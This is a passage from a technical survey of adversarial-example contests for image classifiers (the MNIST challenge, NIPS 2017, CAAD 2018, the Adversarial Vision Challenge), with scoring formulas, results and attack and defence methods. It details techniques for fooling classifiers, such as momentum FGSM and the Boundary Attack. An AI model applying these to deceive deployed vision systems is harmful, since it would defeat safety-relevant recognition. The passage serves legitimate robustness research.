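| Elastic-net, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| Elastic-net, confidence 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |

The advantage was larger when the attack had to produce a specific wrong label. Elastic-net succeeded on up to 98.5% of the digits and PGD on 68.5%.

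The elastic-net examples that Sharma and Chen printed look much cleaner than PGD examples with the same L-infinity distance. But they come from the confidence-10 setting, which succeeded 39.9% of the time, not the one that reached 99.6%. At confidence 50, the average L2 distance was 5.84, and Mądry and colleagues had already warned that changes with an L2 length of 4.5 could confuse a human. So these results don't show that nearly every digit has an inconspicuous adversarial example that transfers. Still, 39.9% is a high success rate for an attack that used neither the network's weights nor queries to it.

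The L-infinity limit of 0.3 also allows changes that people notice easily, even though it forbids adding a single white dot. Sharma and Chen found that PGD at this limit produced visible noise all over the digits, although those examples rarely transferred.

The exact limit mattered too. Srinivasan and colleagues measured 93.71% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.3, but only 0.02% at 0.4. At 0.3, the MIT network leads one of Schott and colleagues' networks by 88% to 77%, but they point out that theirs would have been far ahead at a limit of 0.35.

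Training with a larger limit doesn't solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network at 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35%, even on clean images. That is exactly the share of 1s in the test set, so the network presumably classified every image as a 1. A limit of 0.3 was roughly the most that this design and training method could handle, so testing at 0.3 gives a favorable picture of the model's robustness.

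The limit is still useful because it gives every entrant the same task and a script can check it quickly. Mądry and colleagues called better measures of visual similarity an important direction for research, and later contests tried dropping the pixel limit.

### What happened under other limits

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks against L2 attacks as well, using PGD, and the MNIST network seemed to do very well. Later tests with gradient-free attacks gave a completely different picture:

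| Test | Network | Limit | Accuracy under a gradient attack | Accuracy under a gradient-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schott and colleagues | Released challenge network | L2, 1.5 | 88% | 37% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | MIT group's network | L2, 2.0 | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | MIT group's network | L2, 3.0 | 12.7% | 0.6% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | Retrained | L2, 2.0 | 78.1% | 14.0% |
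| Tramèr and Boneh | Retrained | L1, 10 | 66.9% | 15.0% |

Here the thresholds do mask the gradients. An L2 limit of 2 lets an attacker turn four pixels from black to white, since the square root of four is two. This switches on the filters at those pixels and in effect adds ink to the digit. But the gradient at a black pixel is almost zero, so PGD can't identify which four pixels to change. When Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around a digit, it was flat and then rose suddenly. The Boundary Attack avoids the problem because it uses no gradients.

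The L-infinity limit rules these changes out because they move at least one pixel by more than 0.3, even though they can be small overall. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.3, which the limit allows, gives an L2 distance of 8.4, while half the digits that Schott and colleagues tested had an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 1.4.

Another comparison by Tramèr and Boneh shows how misleading PGD could be. They trained a second network against L2 attacks. Under L2 PGD, it kept 74.7% accuracy, less than the 78.1% of the first network, which was trained without L2 attacks. Under the strongest combination of L2 attacks, the second network kept 71.8% and the first only 11.3%, slightly more than the 8.5% of an undefended network.

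Srinivasan and colleagues report some of the most extreme figures. With an L2 limit of 4, PGD left the MIT network with 92.68% accuracy and the Carlini–Wagner attack left it with 85.53%. The elastic-net attack left 0.01% and the Boundary Attack 1.10%, but their table gives no distance limit for the Boundary Attack, only 5,000 steps. An attack that can change an image without limit will eventually succeed, so we can't infer from the 1.10% how small the changes were. Still, an undefended network kept 32.39% in the same test, which suggests that the MIT network was easier to attack.

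The PGD figure is also hard to reconcile with the work of Andriushchenko and colleagues, who cut accuracy to 57.6% with a single PGD run at a smaller L2 limit of 3. When most gradients are close to zero, the result may depend heavily on step sizes and running time. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) reports, for example, that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed thousands of iterations to make progress on the MIT group's MNIST model, and attributes the slow fall in accuracy to the near-zero gradients, not real resistance.

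*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) adds some evidence for this explanation. Among MNIST networks trained against several kinds of perturbation at once, those with more thresholding filters were more vulnerable to gradient-free L1 and L2 attacks, though this is only a correlation.

A CIFAR-10 network can resist one type of perturbation but not another, even without gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained one with the challenge's architecture and an L-infinity limit of 4, half the challenge's limit. Its accuracy was 71.0% against L-infinity attacks and 16.4% against L1 attacks. This time the gradient-based attacks caused most of the drop, and accuracy against the gradient-free attack was 52.7%.

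### Rotations and changes of brightness

Some changes leave a digit legible but are large by any pixel measure. Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees and then ran a gradient attack with the usual limit of 0.3. The rotation alone caused under 5% errors, but the combination reduced the MIT network's accuracy to 65%, and to below 50% when they also flipped five random pixels. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker choose, for each digit, between an ordinary L-infinity attack and a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to three pixels. Their retrained network's accuracy was 91.1% against the L-infinity attack alone, but 0.2% when the attacker could choose.

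Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2018), in *Structure-Preserving Transformation*, changed the brightness of whole images. Their attack replaces each pixel value x with

$$g(x)=\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{11} w_i\,x^{\gamma_i}\Big)$$

where the exponents γ run from 0.04 to 25 and the attack learns the eleven weights w. Pixels that had the same shade before still have the same shade afterwards, so the digit keeps its shape, but it may now be dark grey on light grey. The attack cut the MIT network's accuracy to 9.79% with access to the weights and to 9.80% without.

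Peng and colleagues compare these figures with the leaderboard's 88.79% and 92.76%, but concede that the comparison is "a bit unfair" because their attack has no small-perturbation limit. The network would also get exactly 9.80% by answering "0" to every test image, and they noticed that their altered images often all received the same label. The attack may have moved the images so far from the training data that the network could no longer tell them apart. A light background alone would put nearly every pixel above the first layer's thresholds. This is still a real weakness, since people can easily read the digits, but it doesn't show how robust the network is to perturbations within 0.3.

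### Did the challenge claim more than it tested?

Schott and colleagues say that the MIT defence "overfits" to the L-infinity measure. Tramèr and Boneh call that criticism somewhat unfair, because the network does exactly what it was trained to do. The challenge's rules allowed only one kind of change, up to a set limit, so fooling the network with a rotated digit does not count as beating it at that task.

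Tramèr and Boneh also argue that some trade-off may be unavoidable, and they prove it for a simple artificial dataset. Each example has one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. An attacker with a small L1 limit can flip the strong feature, and one with a tiny L-infinity limit can flip the correlation of all the weak ones. Flipping an example's strong feature makes it look just like an example of the opposite class with its weak features flipped, so a classifier can't get both right. Its accuracies against the two attackers add up to at most 100%, which is no better on average than guessing. Real digits needn't behave this way, but when Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together, the best one kept only 52.4% accuracy against an attacker who could choose among them.

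In the abstract of their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues call their methods "in a certain sense, universal" and describe a guarantee that "would protect against any adversary". In the body of the paper, the guarantee covers only allowed changes to the image, and holds only if training brings the worst-case loss close to zero, which it did not on CIFAR-10. They also predict that a network trained to withstand PGD will withstand a range of attacks that "encompasses all current approaches". Within the L-infinity limit, this prediction has held up reasonably well on MNIST, where the best white-box entry in four years lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points more than the organisers' own PGD attack.

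"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also made a claim about L2 robustness, which has not held up. It said that the MNIST network "retains significant resistance" to L2 changes and has quite good accuracy even at 4.5, and its plot put the median change needed to fool the network above 5. The Boundary Attack brought that median down to 1.4. The challenge promised only L-infinity robustness, but that doesn't excuse the paper's separate claim about L2. The paper had tested that claim only with PGD, and the network's first layer blocks the gradients PGD needs to find the pixels that an L2 attack must change.

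## How did the 2017 NIPS contest score attacks on unseen defences?

An attack's score was the share of images on which it fooled a defence, averaged over every working defence in the contest. A defence's score was its accuracy, averaged over every working attack. Neither side saw the other's final entries in advance. The winning defence classified 95.3% of the attacked images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under the most effective attack against it.

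### Programs instead of image files

Google Brain opened the contest in July 2017 and set the final deadline for 1 October, with three optional practice rounds in between. The contest had three tracks. A non-targeted attack had to make a classifier give any wrong label, and a targeted attack had to make it give the wrong label that the organisers chose for each image. In the defence track, teams entered classifiers.

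Teams in the NIPS contest submitted programs, rather than altered images as in the MIT challenges. The organisers ran the programs themselves, which let them test every entry on 5,000 secret photographs. The photographs fitted the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a public dataset, so that teams could start from existing classifiers. Teams also received 1,000 similar images for development.

The secret images came in batches of 100. For each batch, the organisers randomly picked an L-infinity limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 and gave it to the attack. If an attack exceeded the limit, their software moved the image back within it, whereas the MIT script would have rejected the whole file. Each program had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image, which ruled out the long searches that later determined rankings on the MNIST leaderboard.

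Attackers could not access or even query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer. They also lacked the correct labels. Sangxia Huang, whose attacks came second in both tracks, used a public classifier to predict them.

The contest's photographs were easier to classify than ordinary ImageNet images. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the organisers labelled new pictures with a trained classifier and then checked the labels by hand, which probably left few pictures that such classifiers get wrong. The Inception v3 network misclassified 3.1% of the clean development images, compared with about 23% of a sample of ImageNet validation images. A score of 95% in the contest is therefore less impressive than 95% on ImageNet would be.

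### The scoring formulas

Let N be the number of images, D the set of working defences and A the set of working attacks, targeted and non-targeted together. For image I_k, y_k is the correct label and t_k the target label. The three scores were

$$S_{\text{non-targeted}}(a)=\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d(a(I_k))\neq y_k\big]$$

$$S_{\text{targeted}}(a)=\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d(a(I_k,t_k))=t_k\big]$$

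$$S_{\text{defence}}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big]$$

An attack earned one point each time it fooled one defence on one image, and a defence earned one point for each correct label. Dividing by the number of possible points put every score between 0 and 1.

A program that crashed or ran out of time got no points for the images it failed to process, and the organisers excluded it when scoring the opposing programs. If a defence crashed on even one image, it didn't count towards any attacker's score, so attackers couldn't gain points by making images that crashed a classifier.

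After the contest, the organisers calculated worst-case scores, which did not affect the ranking. A defence's worst-case score is its accuracy against its most damaging attack. For a non-targeted attack, it is the success rate against the defence that resisted it best:

$$W(d)=\min_{a\in A}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big]\qquad W(a)=\min_{d\in D}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d(a(I_k))\neq y_k\big]$$

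### How the two scores can disagree

Suppose three attacks are each run against three defences. The first three columns of figures give each defence's accuracy in per cent, and an attack's success rate is 100 minus that accuracy.

| | Defence P | Defence Q | Defence R | Attack's average success | Attack's worst-case success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 98 | 45 | 70 | 29 | 2 |
| Attack B | 80 | 50 | 65 | 35 | 20 |
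| Attack C | 20 | 85 | 15 | 60 | 15 |
| Defence's average accuracy | 66 | 60 | 50 | | |
| Defence's worst-case accuracy | 20 | 45 | 15 | | |

P is the best defence and C the best attack on average, but in the worst case Q is the best defence and B the best attack. P is a good choice if attackers pick one of the three attacks at random, but an attacker who can try all three will use C against it.

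A defence's average also depends on which attacks other teams submit. If two more teams submit copies of attack A, P's average rises to 78.8% and Q's falls to 54%, but their worst-case scores stay the same.

This mattered in the real contest because targeted attacks counted towards the defence scores. They made up 65 of the 156 attacks submitted, and Kurakin and colleagues describe them as much weaker than non-targeted ones, so they probably raised most defences' averages.

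### The results

The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The published tables give both raw points and scores, and dividing one by the other shows how many entries counted. For the winning defence and the winning non-targeted attack:

$$\frac{691{,}044}{0.953164}\approx 725{,}000=145\times 5{,}000\qquad\qquad \frac{410{,}363}{0.781644}\approx 525{,}000=105\times 5{,}000$$

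The contest therefore tested defences against 145 attacks and attacks against 105 defences. The other 11 attacks and two defences presumably crashed or ran out of time on at least one image.

| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
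| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

| Rank | Non-targeted attack | Average success | Worst-case success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| 2 | Sangxia | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| 3 | Stanford & Suns | 77.4% | 27.2% |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% |
| 5 | toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% |
| 44 | Organisers' best baseline (FGSM) | 34.6% | 1.7% |

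TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, won all three tracks. Its defence made 33,956 errors in 725,000 tries, or 5,000 images for each of 145 attacks. A single attack caused about 4,400 of those errors, while the other 144 averaged about 205 each, or 4% of the images. An average over so many mostly harmless attacks can hide one that succeeds on most images.

Rafael Moraes's defence, in 24th place, had the highest worst-case score. It made nearly three times as many errors in total as TSAIL's, but its accuracy never fell below 53.6%. The worst-case score is a better estimate of robust accuracy than the overall score, because both are upper bounds and the worst-case score is lower. But 53.6% may still be far too high, since no attacker had targeted that defence specifically.

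The two best non-targeted attacks were half a percentage point apart on average, but Huang's was far more reliable. It averaged gradients over several slightly distorted copies of each image, which may have helped against defences that resize or filter their input.

The best targeted attack hit its target 40.2% of the time, and every targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero.

### The momentum attack

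TSAIL's winning attacks modified iterated FGSM, which is PGD without the random starting point. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe the problem they wanted to solve. A single FGSM step often fails even on the surrogate, while many small steps overfit it. Their attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows the signs of the total:

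$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\rVert_1}\qquad\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\frac{\varepsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{t+1})$$

T is the number of steps, and μ sets how much of the old total carries over. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. With μ = 0, the method is ordinary iterated FGSM. The winning entries used μ = 1, which adds up all the gradients so far.

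Suppose the scaled gradient at one pixel is +0.5, then −0.2, then +0.4. Iterated FGSM moves the pixel up, down and up, so it ends one step above where it started. With momentum, the running totals are +0.5, +0.3 and +0.7, so the pixel moves up three times.

Dong and colleagues computed examples on Inception v3 with a limit of 16 and tried them on other networks. These are three of the results, as success rates:

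| Attack | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4, undefended | Inception-ResNet v2, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 4.8% |
| Iterated FGSM, 10 steps | 100.0% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Momentum, 10 steps | 100.0% | 48.8% | 7.8% |

The defended network was trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples from other networks to the training data. Adding momentum to the attack helped little on its own. When Dong and colleagues attacked six other networks together, two of them similarly defended, the success rate rose to 23.3%, compared with 9.9% for the same ensemble without momentum.

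They suggest that momentum helps because a steadier direction carries the search past small peaks in the loss that only the surrogate has. They also mention a simpler explanation, that steady steps produce a larger total change. Each step is ε/T long, so a pixel reaches the limit only if all its steps go the same way. Their tests with an L2 limit don't show which explanation is right, because there too the steps add up to the full limit only if they all point in the same direction.

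The attack suited a contest with no queries and a short time limit. The non-targeted entry took ten steps against a weighted average of the class scores of eight public networks, four of them adversarially trained. It took a median of 423 seconds per batch, out of the 500 allowed. Many defenders had started from the same public networks, so the eight often matched part of the target. The organisers' best baseline defence was one of the eight, which helps explain that defence's worst-case score of 1.9%.

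In the targeted track, the team found that its examples did not transfer at all, so it concentrated on a few networks that defenders were likely to use. It ran 40 steps against two of them when the perturbation limit was small and 20 steps against five when it was larger. Its 40.2% score therefore reflects how many defenders reused public networks more than how well the attack worked against unknown ones.

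### The high-level guided denoiser

TSAIL's defence cleaned each image before classifying it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained a network to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel. This removed some of the noise, but accuracy on attacked images with a perturbation limit of 4 rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%, because the small errors that remained grew from layer to layer inside the classifier.

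They therefore trained the denoiser on what the classifier computes from the image. The denoiser D estimates the attacker's change to the altered image x′ and subtracts it, and its loss compares the result with the clean image x at a late layer l of the classifier f:

$$\hat{x}=x'-D(x')\qquad\qquad L=\lVert f_l(\hat{x})-f_l(x)\rVert_1$$

The classifier's weights stay fixed while the denoiser is trained. A version that compared the class scores raised accuracy in the same test to 75.2%, close to the undefended classifier's 76.7% on clean images. The denoised images had more pixel noise than the attacked ones. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser partly removes the attacker's change and partly adds a helpful change of its own.

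The contest entry put a separate denoiser in front of each of four public classifiers and averaged their class scores. It compared features from the last convolutional layer. The team trained it on 20,000 ImageNet photographs altered by 14 kinds of attack, mostly iterated attacks on ensembles of networks. These attacks closely resembled those that rivals were likely to submit.

The denoiser entry also benefited from the secrecy. A rival might have one of the four classifiers but not the denoiser in front of it, and would then be optimising the attack against a different system. The entry misclassified 1.7% of the development images without any attack. If the secret images were similar, the average attack added only about three percentage points to its error rate.

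The runner-up, iyswim, relied on the same gap in the attackers' knowledge. It randomly resized and padded each image and averaged over 30 such versions. Its classifier was the organisers' best baseline, so comparing their scores in the table gives a fairly direct measure of what the randomness added. Average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 92.4%, and worst-case accuracy from 1.9% to 25.2%.

### When attackers could see the defence

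Both defences failed under white-box attack. Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and its classifier as one network and ran PGD through both. With a perturbation limit of 2, half the smallest in the contest, accuracy fell from 75% under a transfer attack to 0%. For the defence that used random resizing and padding, accuracy fell from 36% to about 1% when they averaged the gradient over random draws.

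Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, confirmed the result for the denoiser using the team's own code. Unmodified PGD with a limit of 4 cut accuracy to 0% and produced the chosen wrong label every time. The denoiser didn't mask its gradients. The earlier "white-box" tests had computed examples on the classifier without the denoiser, and Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that these attacks assumed an attacker unaware of the defence.

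Liao and colleagues argued that defences against black-box attacks matter more than defences against white-box ones, because real attackers rarely have the model's weights. Athalye and Carlini replied that even a black-box attacker may know which kind of defence is in use and lack only its exact parameters. By that standard the contest was an easy test for defenders, since attackers had to guess both the kind of defence and its parameters. The 95.3% fairly measures accuracy against the attacks entered in the contest, but not how accurate the defence would be once attackers knew its design.

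### CAAD 2018: a larger limit and a stricter score

The contest's successor, the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), retested the ideas behind the 2017 defences after the 2017 code had become public. Kurakin and Goodfellow launched it with Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. GeekPwn (2018), the hacking contest that hosted it, reported nearly a hundred teams and $100,000 in prizes. GeekPwn held a live final in Shanghai, where the winning team made Amazon's celebrity recognition label the host as Arnold Schwarzenegger.

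The online contest kept the three tracks and the ban on queries. According to *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018), it fixed the perturbation limit at 32, twice the previous maximum. It also gave programs 1,000 seconds for 1,000 images, a fifth of the earlier time per image, though on a faster processor.

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports a third change, "all-or-nothing" scoring, which gave a defence credit for an image only if it classified every attack's version correctly. If one attack fools a defence on 30 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 30, the average and worst-case scores are both 70%, but the all-or-nothing score is 40%. This is the same principle as counting an image as broken if any restart succeeds, and it gives the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy of the three scores.

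The 2017 winner did much worse under the new rules. Xie and colleagues tested its denoiser on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images against 2017's five best attacks, with a perturbation limit of 32. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it got 0.04% right, or about 20 images. Without the attacks by iwiwi and toshi_k, which had ranked fourth and fifth, it scored 13.4%. Part of the drop comes from the larger limit, since the winning team had trained the denoiser for a limit of 16.

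Xie and colleagues' entry won the defence track, scoring 50.6% against 48 unknown attacks. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other defence scored below 10%. Xie had led the iyswim team in 2017, but the new defence, unlike that team's, didn't depend on attackers being unaware of it. It used adversarial training with 30-step PGD, as the MIT group had done on much smaller images. It also added blocks inside the network to smooth its intermediate features. Training even a version without these blocks took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

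Adversarial training accounted for most of the result. An adversarially trained network without the new blocks scored 43.1% against the five 2017 attacks, and adding the blocks throughout raised this to 49.5%. The winning entry also kept 40.4% accuracy under 100 steps of white-box PGD with a perturbation limit of 16. That attack aimed for a randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing any error, so an untargeted attack might have lowered accuracy further.

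Sharma, Le and Alzantot won both attack tracks. With less time per image, the 2017 momentum attack could run only seven steps instead of ten, and it placed seventh in a practice round. For the non-targeted track, the team switched to iwiwi's 2017 approach, which used a network trained in advance to produce the changes to each image, much like AdvGAN's generator. They used a network trained for a limit of 16 and doubled its output. On the development images, it fooled the 2017 denoiser 100% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the momentum attack. Neither attack had access to the denoiser.

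For the targeted track, Sharma and colleagues blurred the gradient at each step and randomly resized the image. With ten steps, their method made the old denoiser output the target label on 62.0% of the images, while the 2017 winner's method never did. They could not fully explain why blurring helped so much.

Their defence came third. It kept only the two most significant bits of each colour value, reducing 256 levels to four, added random noise and passed the result to five adversarially trained networks. They reasoned that this would remove any change of up to 32, but each of the four levels spans 64 values, so such a change can still push some values into the next level. The version with noise was 23.8% accurate against their own non-targeted attack. They had noticed that this attack caused most classifiers to label images "jigsaw puzzle", so they made the defence output its second-ranked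 label whenever that label came first, which raised accuracy to 42.0%.

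## How did the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge score attacks that could query the model?

The contest scored an attack by the size of the change it needed to fool a model, rather than by how often it succeeded within a fixed limit. For each image, the attack could send the model up to 1,000 inputs and saw only the predicted label for each. Its score was the median L2 distance between the original images and the altered versions that fooled the five best models. A model's score was the median of the smallest distances that the five best attacks found, so attackers wanted a low score and defenders a high one.

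Researchers from the University of Tübingen, Google Brain, Pennsylvania State University and EPFL ran the contest from July to November 2018. In their proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, they argued that resisting the generic transfer attacks of the 2017 NIPS contest is much easier than resisting attacks tailored to one model. They let attackers see only labels because real systems, such as autonomous cars, rarely reveal gradients or confidence scores.

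The models classified 64-by-64-pixel photographs into the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The full dataset would have required too much computing from entrants, and the organisers considered CIFAR-10's pictures too small because even people often struggle to recognise them. The organisers collected the test images themselves and kept them secret.

### The two scores

Let S be the set of images, A₅ the five best untargeted attacks and M₅ the five best models. If ŝ is the altered version of image s that attack a finds for model m, the scores are

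$$\text{Model}(m)=\underset{s\in S}{\mathrm{median}}\ \min_{a\in A_5}\lVert \hat{s}_{a,m}-s\rVert_2\qquad\qquad \text{Attack}(a)=\underset{s\in S,\ m\in M_5}{\mathrm{median}}\ \lVert \hat{s}_{a,m}-s\rVert_2$$

If an attack failed on an image, the organisers recorded the distance from that image to a uniform grey one. If a model misclassified the unaltered image, the distance was zero, according to *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, a page on AIcrowd, which hosted the contest.

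For example, a small contest might have one model, two attacks and three images. Attack A fails on the third image, which is at a distance of 25 from a plain grey image.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 25 (failed) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Median | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 9.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

The model scores 2.0. Attack A also scores 2.0 and beats B, although B fooled the model every time and A failed on one image in three. Using the mean would put B ahead, but the result would depend heavily on the fairly arbitrary penalty of 25. The organisers chose the median to limit the effect of such outliers. As a result, an attack could fail on every image against two of the five best models and still score well if it needed only small changes against the other three.

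The median is also insensitive to the images on which a model is weakest. If the model misclassified image 1 without any attack, the 0.5 would become 0 and the model's score would stay at 2.0. With many such errors, though, the score falls quickly. If a model misclassifies 40% of the unaltered images, 40% of its distances are zero, and its median is a distance within which the attacks can fool it on a sixth of the remaining images. A model that misclassifies just over 50% scores zero. Defenders therefore couldn't give up much ordinary accuracy for robustness.

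The five leading scores in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* range from 1.600 to 2.293. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as seems likely from the size of these scores, a distance of 1.6 equals changing each of an image's 12,288 colour values by about 0.014, or less than 4 levels out of 255.

### Choosing the five best opponents

The definitions are circular, because the five best attacks are the ones that do best against the five best models, and the five best models are the ones that do best against the five best attacks. To deal with this during the contest, the organisers kept both lists unchanged for weeks at a time. They scored each new entry against the current lists and updated the lists in two larger evaluations before the final.

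Those evaluations were knockout tournaments. The first round tested every attack against every model on 10 images and eliminated the worse half of each group. The next round tested the remaining entries on 20 images, and so on until ten attacks and ten models remained. The last round tested these against each other on the full set of 200 images, or 500 in the final evaluation, to determine the top five.

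In their final report, also called *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the organisers explain what this saved. With 100 attacks, 100 models, 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, a full comparison needs

$$100\times100\times200\times1{,}000=2\times10^{9}\ \text{queries}$$

A model could take up to 40 milliseconds per query, so the comparison would occupy one graphics processor (GPU) for up to 925 days. The knockout needed at most 82 days, mostly for the first two rounds, which take about 46 and 23 days at the same rate.

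The method that used less computation was less reliable, because a model's first-round score depended on only ten images. An unlucky selection of images could eliminate a decent model early, although the best entries were probably safe, since they only had to finish in the top half.

### Which defences the rules excluded

Models had to be deterministic, always giving the same label to the same input. Otherwise an altered image might fool a model on one query and not on the next, and it would be unclear whether the attack had succeeded. The rule excluded defences such as the random resizing that came second in 2017. One of the organisers' baseline models contained noise, but they kept it constant.

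Models also had to be stateless, meaning that earlier queries could not affect their answers. The organisers wanted to stop a model from memorising the original image and giving its label to every altered version that followed. But a real service can keep records of queries, and if one account sends 1,000 nearly identical pictures, the operator could block it or return false answers.

Under a third rule, the attacker succeeded whenever a model failed to classify a legitimate input. This ruled out detectors that refuse to label suspicious images, even though refusing may be sensible in practice. The contest therefore tested how hard it is to fool a classifier without the protections a company might build around it.

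### The Boundary Attack on a small budget

The obvious method for an attacker who sees only labels was the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original. It repeatedly makes a random sideways move that keeps its distance from the original the same, then moves slightly closer if the image is still misclassified. It adjusts the size of the sideways moves so that about half of them leave the image misclassified.

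For example, an attacker could start from (0.1, 0.9, 0.9), which the three-pixel classifier from the first section labels "3", and try to get close to the original image, (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), which is a 7. Searching along the straight line between them, the attacker gets to about (0.40, 0.49, 0.66), 0.39 from the original, before the label changes to "7". A random sideways move then leads to (0.35, 0.48, 0.59), which is equally far away and still labeled "3". From there the attacker can move closer, to a distance of 0.34. The nearest point on the boundary is 0.29 from the original, so a few more lucky moves would nearly reach it.

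Gradient masking doesn't stop the Boundary Attack. Brendel and colleagues tested it on networks trained with defensive distillation, which pushes output probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient vanishes. FGSM failed completely on these networks, but the Boundary Attack still worked, with a median change to the image about 8% longer than on the ordinary network for MNIST and about 50% longer for CIFAR-10.

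The attack's weakness is that it needs many queries. On one ImageNet classifier, it needed an average of 1.2 million predictions per image to converge, 1,200 times what the contest allowed. It makes most of its progress early, but entrants still needed a better way to choose a starting point or a direction.

### The winning attacks

The contest drew 352 participants to the defence track, 96 to the untargeted attack track and 63 to the targeted one, with well over 3,000 submissions in all. The same few teams took most of the top places:

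| Track | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Petuum-CMU | Wilson | JeromeR |
| Untargeted attack | JeromeR | csy530216 | Petuum-CMU |
| Targeted attack | Petuum-CMU | ttbrunner | JeromeR |

JeromeR, a team of two researchers, combined transfer with queries. They ran two white-box attacks on each of 11 surrogate models, giving 22 directions to try on every image. In each direction, they moved away from the original image until the target model's label changed, then located the boundary by binary search. They kept the smallest successful change and refined it with the Boundary Attack. If each direction took 15 queries, all 22 would use 330 and leave 670 for refinement.

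Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) developed one of the two white-box attacks themselves. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* describes an attack that follows the gradient but sets the length of the change separately. The attack shortens the change by a fixed percentage if the current image fools the network, and lengthens it otherwise. This avoids the Carlini–Wagner attack's slow search for a suitable constant. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the new attack took under 10 minutes, while Carlini–Wagner took over 35 hours.

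Six of the 11 surrogates were adversarially trained. The team found that these gave better directions, and gave one example image, where the direction from an adversarially trained surrogate reached the target's boundary after a much smaller change. One image is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the MIT group's tests on CIFAR-10, where a surrogate trained like the target was far more useful than an undefended one.

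When the method failed to produce a particular wrong label, as it often did, the team's targeted entry returned a training image of the desired class. A person would see a picture of something else, but the contest allowed it because there was no perturbation limit. The contest scored a failed attack as if it had returned a grey image, and the training image could be closer to the original than that.

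The runners-up in the untargeted track, Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong, used an evolutionary search that resembles the Boundary Attack but searches a much smaller space. It draws random noise for a 10-by-10 grid, enlarges it to 40 by 40 pixels and places it in the middle of the image, where the main object usually is. It therefore chooses 300 numbers at a time instead of 12,288. Unlike the Boundary Attack, it also records which of those numbers contributed to successful moves and varies them more.

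The attack adjusts the length of its steps towards the original image so that about a fifth of its attempts succeed. If 30% of recent attempts succeeded, it makes the steps about 10% longer, and if only 10% did, it makes them about 10% shorter. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) describes a similar attack on face-recognition systems.

The ttbrunner team, second in the targeted track, kept the Boundary Attack's random moves but made useful ones more likely. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, reasoned that many defences filter out fine-grained noise, so they drew smooth, cloud-like patterns called Perlin noise. They then averaged each random direction with the gradient direction from a surrogate. These are their results against the contest's five best models, with 1,000 queries per image:

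| Attack | Goal | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, ordinary noise | Any wrong label | 11.15 |
| Random guessing, Perlin noise | Any wrong label | 4.28 |
| Boundary Attack | Chosen label | 20.2 |
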